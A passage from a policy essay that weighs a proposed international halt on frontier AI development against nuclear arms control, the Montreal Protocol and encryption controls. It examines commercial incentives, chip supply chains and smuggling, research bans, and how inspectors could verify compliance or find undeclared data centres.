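People once expected nuclear energy, like AI, to transform the economy. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but only about 100 were running that year, mainly because of high building costs, slower growth in demand and fear of accidents. Arms control did not ban nuclear power, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty expressly protects it. The history of nuclear power is therefore poor evidence that countries will give up a profitable technology for the sake of a treaty.

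Fear of nuclear weapons did halt one part of the American industry, commercial reprocessing. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that plutonium can go into new fuel or into weapons. After India's 1974 test, President Ford put commercial reprocessing on hold, and in 1977 President Carter deferred it indefinitely. Private companies had already built most of a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Carter hoped that other countries would follow, but France, Britain and Japan continued. After President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, no company resumed reprocessing, largely because fresh uranium was cheap.

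The United States gave up a business on its own for the sake of non-proliferation, and turned out to lose little by it. A country that halted frontier AI alone would lose far more if its rivals kept going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

Protecting commercial uses of nuclear technology also created a risk. Dodge and Hochberg note that equipment and trained staff from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Leaving chips and engineers in place under an AI halt would carry a similar risk.

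### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The closest nuclear parallel to a ban on a commercial use involves explosions for civil engineering. The American programme, Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The largest crater, about 100 metres deep and 390 metres wide, came from Sedan, a 104-kiloton test in the Nevada desert in July 1962. Planners hoped to blast out a harbour in Alaska and a new canal across Central America. In three later tests, engineers used bombs to free natural gas trapped in rock, but the gas came out slightly radioactive and utilities did not want to sell it.

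The Soviet programme was much larger, with about 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988. Engineers used them to study deep rock, create underground storage and increase the flow of oil. In 1966 they used a 30-kiloton bomb to seal a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for almost three years.

The test bans restricted peaceful nuclear explosions step by step. In 1963 the United States wanted an exception for them, but its negotiators gave this up in Moscow in return for a withdrawal clause. The resulting treaty also banned underground explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border, which was a serious obstacle to digging canals and harbours. A Soviet test in January 1965, which created a reservoir in Kazakhstan, sent debris as far as Japan and drew an American complaint.

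Until June 1996, China pressed for the comprehensive test ban to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions. It then accepted a text that prohibits all nuclear explosions. Members can reconsider peaceful ones at a review conference, but only by consensus. An exemption was a problem because any device able to dig a canal could also destroy a city, and each test could teach its designers something about weapons. India had called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

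This partly answers Dodge and Hochberg. Governments could not tell a commercial activity from a military one, so they banned both, but they gave up little. Congress had stopped funding Plowshare in the 1970s, and the Soviet programme ended eight years before the comprehensive ban. The ban mostly confirmed the end of a disappointing technology, whereas a halt on AI would stop one that investors have more faith in than ever.

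### The Montreal Protocol and its substitutes

Advocates also look outside nuclear history for a ban on a commercial product. Scher cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

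The Montreal Protocol worked very well. It began with a plan to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s, and within five years its members had agreed to a complete phase-out by 1996 in richer countries. Rivals repeatedly lowered a numerical limit, which they never did with the test bans. Poorer countries got extra time and a fund to help them pay for the change. Members also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, much as MIRI's draft would deny AI chips to countries that don't join.

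Scher acknowledges that the industries differ in size, comparing a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's 2025 market value of $4 trillion. But the first figure measures an industry's sales and the second the value of a company's shares. The gap is smaller when sales are compared with sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualized sales of nearly $120 billion, about 12 times Scher's figure for CFCs, or roughly four times after adjusting for inflation. The larger difference is in expectations, since nobody in 1987 thought CFCs would transform the economy.

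The availability of substitutes probably mattered more than the size of the CFC business. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they accounted for only about 2 percent of its sales. After opposing regulation for years, it said in 1986 that it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes cost more, so customers had little reason to switch while CFCs remained legal. A ban would help any company that was ready to sell substitutes. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

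Some manufacturers cheated to save money even though substitutes were available. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the reports appeared. A few years of cheating might defeat a halt on superintelligence, though the ozone layer could withstand it.

Existing models and narrow systems can substitute for some of what a halt would forbid. A hospital could still get software to read scans, for example. But investors are paying for greater general capability, which is what advocates of a halt fear, so there is nothing safer to sell in its place. A reliable method of alignment would change this by making a more capable model safe to sell. DuPont could say roughly when its substitutes for CFCs would be ready, while MIRI's drafters think alignment might take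 decades.

Cutting CFCs and halting AI also differ in what a country gains by acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and that the benefits, mainly avoided skin cancer deaths, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted. American negotiators were therefore asking others to join a policy that was worthwhile for the United States anyway. A country that halted AI alone would bear most of the cost and remove little of the danger.

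### Which replies depend on the size of the risk

Advocates have several replies to the commercial objection, and some should appeal even to a government that considers superintelligence unlikely or harmless. One is to exempt narrow uses, which would lower the economic cost of a halt whatever the risk. MIRI's draft encourages research on applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Under the draft, technical staff could also authorise training runs above the cap for purposes like medicine or self-driving cars. But general-purpose models bring in most of the money, and inspectors would have to tell every large exempt run from a forbidden one, as they would have had to do with peaceful nuclear explosions.

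Another reply is to reward countries that join with access to supervised chips. Members could buy these chips from one another with a presumption of approval. This would be worth a lot to a country that makes no chips of its own. It would also help China, which American export controls now bar from buying the best chips. The United States would gain little, since American companies already get the chips they want, and it would have to give up its export controls on China.

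Scher and colleagues add that a halt would prevent other harms, including mass unemployment caused by AI. Some of the profit that investors expect from AI would come from replacing workers, who might therefore support a halt even if they do not fear extinction. Their support would be broad but might not last, since a government could also protect them through taxes and benefits while development continued.

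The remaining reply is that extinction outweighs any profit. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and they argue that regulators in other fields refuse to accept risks hundreds of times less likely. The strength of this reply depends entirely on the estimated chance of extinction. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at about $4,400 trillion. A halt's value to the United States depends on how much it would reduce the chance of losing them all.

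| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Value to the United States |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | $440 trillion |
| 1 point | $44 trillion |
| 0.1 point | $4.4 trillion |
| 0.01 point | $0.44 trillion |

Reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth more than a year of American economic output, while reducing it by a hundredth of a point would be worth less than Anthropic's shares. The method is crude, since regulators designed the figure for small risks to a few people. It also leaves out everyone outside the United States and the lives that more capable AI might save through faster medical research. These gaps matter less than the disagreement about the size of the risk, which serious people's estimates put at levels that differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

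The replies that do not depend on this estimate of the risk point to ways of reducing the economic loss from a halt, but they do not remove the largest part of that loss, which is the expected value of more capable general models. A government that considers the risk tiny would have little reason to accept losing that value.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, yet his company has just raised $81 billion. If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would take its customers and continue the same work. Even people who accept high estimates of the risk are therefore likely to give up the money only if they are confident that their competitors will have to stop too.

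## How widely AI development is spread

The more widely the ability to build frontier AI has spread, the more competitors a halt would have to stop. Some critics of the nuclear comparison think this ability has already spread too far. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries can make, while AI depends largely on knowledge and software, which people can copy.

### The argument from excludable inputs

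Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the nuclear non-proliferation system is essentially an export cartel, which works because its members control materials that outsiders cannot easily get. They call such inputs excludable. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but they consider it a poor substitute because smugglers move chips across borders, rivals will learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. A finished model is software, and its owner often has commercial reasons to spread it.

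Klyman and Piliero (2024) objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describing AI development as "spanning tens of firms and countries". They wrote that companies had built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two. But they conceded that governments could control computing power, since few countries make the necessary chips. They worried more about what happens after training, because a released model spreads freely and users can cheaply remove its safety restrictions.

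Knowledge of nuclear weapons also spread. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and by 1967 they had a credible design. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer working in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and his network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But fissile material remained hard to make, and even improved bomb designs needed kilograms of it. In AI, better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, so controlling chips works only as long as a dangerous model needs many of them.

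### The leading companies and those close behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows some of the highest scores in its data from May 2026.

| Company | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 |
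| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 152 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 150 |

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index by November. Epoch AI also found that every model that led it between 2023 and the start of 2026 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. Frontier development is therefore concentrated in two countries, not "tens of countries", and a halt would at first have to stop fewer than a dozen companies.

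Others are not far behind, mainly because of open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with suitable hardware run them. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months in early 2026, but the estimate depends heavily on the test. For skill at cyberattacks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, so the longer lag is probably more accurate. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, likewise put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind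 the frontier.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead had shrunk much faster than expected. The headline overstates the result, since Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. But Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters within weeks, and nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public.

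Following the leaders also takes far less computation than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and may have taken more than ten times as much computation. Two thousand H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed could train Kimi K2.5 in about five weeks. At the 2025 price in MIRI's draft, those chips would cost about $60 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. The full cost is higher, because a developer also needs skilled staff, data and many trial runs. Followers can save on these by learning from the leaders' publications or training on the answers of stronger models, but under a halt they would have no new leader to copy.

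### A supply chain with few suppliers

Chip production is much more concentrated than model development. The table combines figures from Scher and colleagues with those of Epoch AI.

| Stage | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD and Amazon |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML only |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90 percent |
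| Packaging of processor and memory together | TSMC, almost entirely |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process that most AI chips use. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers in the table took more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. By comparison, more than a dozen countries have enriched uranium. The best AI chips are easier to withhold today than enrichment technology has been for decades, so Horowitz and Kahn are wrong about the present. Their stronger point is that the chips may not stay this easy to withhold.

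The quantity of chips is a more immediate problem. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s. A thousandth of that would be enough to train another Kimi K2.5, so a halt could fail even if inspectors tracked 99.9 percent of new chips.

### Smuggling under American export controls

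The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The case involved 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. Each normally holds eight chips, so together they had the computing power of roughly 2,400 H100s and could have reached the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about five days. A single server slightly exceeds the draft's limit of 16 H100s for an unregistered cluster.

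American prosecutors have described similar schemes involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026). The accused allegedly used shell companies and false paperwork, while the agency that polices the trade had little money. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes) reports that some equipment went through Southeast Asia under new labels, and that Washington has announced licence requirements for advanced chips shipped to five countries. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a CBS News investigation also found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

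The record of chip export controls shows what a poorly funded system run mainly by one government can achieve when buyers in a rival country want the goods. A halt would have two advantages over these controls, because China would have promised to help and inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered site. But a halt would also have to let fewer chips through. Export controls are useful if they slow China down, even when thousands of chips get past them, whereas a few thousand missing chips could be enough to make a halt fail.

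### China's own chips

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that export controls would encourage substitutes, and China is now replacing American chips with its own. Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate China's market for AI servers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Analysts expect Chinese suppliers to meet 90 percent of domestic demand for AI accelerators (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

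Huawei has a large share of China's home market but a limited supply of chips. The Straits Times (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027 and that the company still trails Nvidia's best. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought the training version forward by nine months but admits it cannot make enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

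A second supply chain would mainly add factories to monitor in a halt that includes China. Most other countries would still have to buy from one of the two chains. If China refused to join, its own production would make it very hard for others to stop it by withholding chips, and stopping it this way gets harder every year.

### What cheaper AI puts out of reach

The price of using AI at a given level of performance has been falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that it may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and threefold a year on another.

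These are costs of using models, so they give little direct evidence of who can train a new one, but they do show how quickly an existing capability spreads beyond control. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. Some of the capabilities that have already spread are dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

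Scher and colleagues accept that a halt could not stop people from using models whose parameters are already public. They propose capping further training of these models at 10^23 FLOP. An unregistered cluster just under the 16-chip limit could reach that in about ten weeks, so the cap would be hard to enforce against small groups. Nuclear inspectors faced no comparable problem, because reactors cannot be copied and shared online. If governments delay a halt, secret projects could start from more capable public models.

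### How long the frontier would stay narrow

Advocates of a halt reply that few people can build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An Amazon laboratory head said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model. Many more people have some of the relevant skills. About 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

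Governments could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people, but small teams are easier to hide. The technical papers on three leading Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2) each list fewer than 200 contributors, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. Developing frontier AI may also take fewer people as AI systems do more of the research.

Without a halt, only a few developers would probably remain at the frontier, because the leaders keep spending more. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. But safety depends on how many developers can reach a dangerous level, even if they are not first. At recent rates of improvement, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 within about four years. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a site that small. The number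 of companies that a halt would have to stop could grow from a few now to dozens by 2030.

A halt would slow the spread of AI development because developers behind the frontier would have no better models to learn from, monitored factories would supply fewer chips to outsiders, and hidden chips would wear out or become obsolete. But better methods could still let developers with less hardware catch up. Advocates are therefore right that few developers are at the frontier for now, but this would stay true for decades only if the halt also slowed research.

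### Why MIRI would restrict research

Steady improvement in methods would weaken a cap on computation over time, which is one reason to restrict research. Scher and colleagues give two more. One is that a sudden advance could make small clusters dangerous with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. The other is that someone might find an approach to AI that needs far less computing power than current methods.

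Their draft would sort sensitive research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work under monitoring, but member countries would have to prohibit "banned" work and could not fund, teach or publish it. Each member would set up an agency to advise researchers, punish violations and contain accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on banned topics, track their jobs and place auditors in selected organisations.

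### The "born secret" rule and the Progressive case

The "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on the design of atomic weapons and the production of their materials, including ideas that private citizens worked out on their own, unless the government released it.

The government tested the rule in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. During the dispute, a researcher found weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information as the article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published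 the article. An appeals court had heard arguments but never decided the case, which left the rule's constitutionality unsettled.

The case is a weak precedent for a lasting ban on ideas, since the government won a delay of about six months and then lost control of the information. The leak did little visible harm because a hydrogen bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium for the fission bomb that sets it off. By contrast, a more efficient way to train AI would be immediately useful to anyone who already had chips.

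A ban would be easier to impose in some countries than in others. American researchers could challenge it under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Chinese government faces no comparable obstacle at home, but the United States would struggle to tell whether China was enforcing the ban or only keeping its researchers' results secret.

### Jobs for weapons scientists

The draft's other nuclear precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 with Western and Japanese funding to give former Soviet weapons scientists paid civilian work. Scher and colleagues cite it as a model for tracking researchers' employment and for rewarding those who give up banned work.

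Paying AI researchers to stop would be affordable. Grants of $1 million a year for 5,000 people would cost $5 billion a year, less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But modest grants meant a great deal to Soviet weapons scientists because they had lost their incomes when their state collapsed, whereas many AI researchers are already rich, and some believe strongly in what they are building. A grant also would not hold someone whose government wanted the work done in secret. Even the programme for Soviet scientists depended on the Russian government's consent, and Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center, which paid the grants, and did so in 2015.

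### Closing an open field

Nuclear physics was also an open field before it became secret. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American scientists began holding back papers on fission in 1940, which slowed the spread of details but also alerted the Soviet Union to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had disappeared from the journals and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

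The wartime government employed most of the important nuclear scientists and owned the materials they needed, which made secrecy much easier to enforce. AI researchers, by contrast, work for competing companies and universities in many countries. A ban on publication could not withdraw anything already in print. It would also change less at the leading American companies, which already keep many of their methods secret, than at universities or at the Chinese companies that publish their models and technical papers.

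Encryption is a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are, because it was also commercial software that academics studied openly. Scher and colleagues cite American rules that treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. Those rules held back American companies, but the encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and the US government had largely given up the controls by 2000. This precedent counts more against a research ban than for one.

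Scher and colleagues would start a ban on AI research by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want legal, respectable jobs. A halt on training would also stop the large experiments that show which ideas work. Together these measures could plausibly slow progress a great deal. But a fixed cap on computation would require holding progress to about 20 percent a year for decades, which is much harder. Neither the nuclear rules nor those on encryption achieved anything comparable in a field this open.

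The ban would also have to cover research that AI systems do themselves. If the models that the draft lets people keep using can do such research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask those models to do, and there is no precedent for that in nuclear secrecy law.

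## The absence of a visible weapon

Critics who say that AI lacks a visible weapon make two objections. The first is that inspectors would have nothing to count, because a dangerous model is a computer file and the chips that produced it also do harmless work. The second is that nothing about AI has frightened governments the way Hiroshima did. Afina and Lewis (2023) made both objections in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They pointed out that inspectors can detect tiny traces of bomb materials, whereas AI is intangible, and they saw "no hard scientific evidence" that it posed a catastrophic risk. Better monitoring might answer the first objection, but it would not make governments afraid enough to want a halt.

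### Why some technologies are hard to limit

Nearly all military technologies also have civilian uses, yet governments have managed to limit only some of them. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe traced the difference to two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When it is low, a government needs closer inspection to be sure that a rival is complying. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, letting inspectors in is riskier because they will see much more than what they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies by these properties, including the examples below.

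| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles after about 1970: agreements that satellites could check | Warships: agreements between the world wars, without inspectors |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, later spacecraft, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements, and a weak one on biological weapons |

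The military and civilian forms of a technology can become easier to distinguish over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its spacecraft as for its missiles. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could tell them apart, so SALT I needed no inspectors.

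By the late 1970s spacecraft had become harder to classify, because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control agreements to be out of reach for AI too, because military AI will look like civilian AI from outside, and access deep enough to tell them apart would expose too much sensitive information. They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities, and acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That approach would not work against a superintelligence whose first serious misbehaviour was fatal.

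Their prediction is about military AI, however. A halt would ban large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from using an existing one, which is a narrower question than distinguishing military models from civilian ones. The problem of integration would remain, because one data centre may serve shops, banks and intelligence agencies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an analysis for the security website War on the Rocks, places large AI clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are big and fixed, and biotechnology, in which the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon.

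### How much inspection a deal can bear

Governments often refuse the inspections that would make an agreement work. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could use the information to win a war or an arms race.

They express the need for transparency as a condition that a deal must meet. Leaving out a discount for delay, a country will comply if:

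[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that others detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the largest reward the deal can offer for complying. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, since a cheater forfeits the reward if it is caught or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known, and the right-hand side is the expected profit.

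Suppose that λ is 5 percent, G is 100, k is 1 and S is 10. Cheating is not worthwhile if others have at least a 37 percent chance of detecting it. If either the gain or the chance of success doubles, the chance of detection must be at least about 89 percent.

This works against a halt if governments think they could control a superintelligence, because the prize would be enormous and a training run takes weeks or months. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a single violation matters more. But if a government shared MIRI's belief that a superintelligence would kill its makers, G would be negative and the condition would hold even without monitoring. How much inspection a halt needs therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about the danger.

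Strong monitoring may also be too dangerous for a country to allow. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France demanded inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

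Coe and Vaynman also find, more hopefully, that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The prospects for an AI deal therefore depend heavily on what else an inspector would learn inside a data centre.

### Telling training from use

Baker and colleagues think that broad measurements such as power draw might be enough to show whether chips are training a model or only running one. But part of reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers, because the model generates large numbers of answers between adjustments to its parameters. Inspectors who wanted to be certain would need to see more, and Daley describes what a rival could learn from that access.

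| What inspectors would see | What a rival could also learn |
|---|---|
| The number of chips and how they connect | How quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, and where the bottlenecks are |
| When chips are available and when they fail | How reliable the country's computing is |
| Regular totals of the computing done | When a company runs its experiments |
| The work itself | How the company trains models, and which sites do national-security work |

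Better technology may not solve this. The same AI tools that detect a forbidden training run can extract secrets from records that seemed harmless, and a government must also worry about what a rival's future tools will find in stored data. Daley expects the difficulties to make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The 1963 dispute over the number of inspections involved both the fear of spying and demands for stricter checks, and the negotiators got past it only by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

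Daley calls the analogy between AI and nuclear arms control "methodological, not strategic". People can learn from the nuclear record how to think about verification, but some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. There may be no similar basis for agreement in an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly. In Daley's example agreement, the United States and China would declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them, while development continued. This is much weaker than a halt, which would need more certainty and so probably more intrusive monitoring. A halt would be easier to monitor in one respect, since a data centre that only ran existing models would have no new training methods to reveal.

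His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design the monitoring so that evidence of compliance comes out separately from everything else and the inspected country can check exactly what information has left the site. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has yet shown that a whole monitoring system could do this against a hostile government.

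### Auditors inside the companies

Some advocates would rather not wait for such technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which the United States and China would place auditors in each other's leading AI companies. The auditors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use. They could also use AI agents to search this material for signs of a violation. Companies already collect most of the information for their own purposes, so the system could start quickly. It could enforce more specific rules than a cap on FLOP, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

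Whole-Lab Inspection would provide a great deal of transparency by giving up most of the companies' secrecy. The essay argues that they have little left to lose, because their employees change jobs and publish research, and a foreign government can bribe insiders or break into networks. That is a fair point about any single secret, but an auditor could read the whole archive rather than the fragments a spy gets, and would also learn where the company was most vulnerable to sabotage. Chatham House, the London institute that published Afina and Lewis's article, says China cannot accept outside access to confidential model parameters and training processes.

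A full halt would reduce the commercial cost of this openness, because a better training method earns little while nobody is allowed to use it. But the method would still be valuable to a government planning a breakout, so the auditors might learn what their own country needed to cheat.

The essay compares its auditors to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors saw much less than the auditors would. The Americans who monitored the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty could not go inside it. But the auditors would see only the companies that admitted them, and a government could move a forbidden project to a military site. Whole-Lab Inspection therefore still depends on finding undeclared data centres.

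### Finding undeclared data centres

A model is a file that no satellite can photograph, but the chips that train it use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find sites of different sizes, along with the physical signs described in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The last column assumes that H100s run at half speed with 16-bit numbers.

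| H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues' judgement | Signs from outside | Time to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Very large site, drawing about 100 megawatts | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | About 10 megawatts; rows of cooling towers | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 1 megawatt; chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 23 days |
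| 100 | Hard below this size | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months |

A site with 10,000 chips is easiest to recognise by its cooling. It needs only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records also become less useful below about 10 megawatts, because smaller data centres are far more numerous. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

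A large data centre may not be used for AI, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Heat images can at least suggest that a building contains working computers, because the temperature of such a building may change little during the day. Baker and colleagues would also check the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips.

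These estimates mostly assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government secretly running sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They also approach the problem by counting chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

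A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight months to perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's cap, and a site with 1,000 would need over six years. The small sites that investigators are most likely to miss could therefore exceed the cap but, for now, could not quickly complete a much larger run. Better methods would weaken this protection, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail. But if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, no new chips could reach a hidden site, so the search would have to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement.

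### Hiroshima and the treaties that followed

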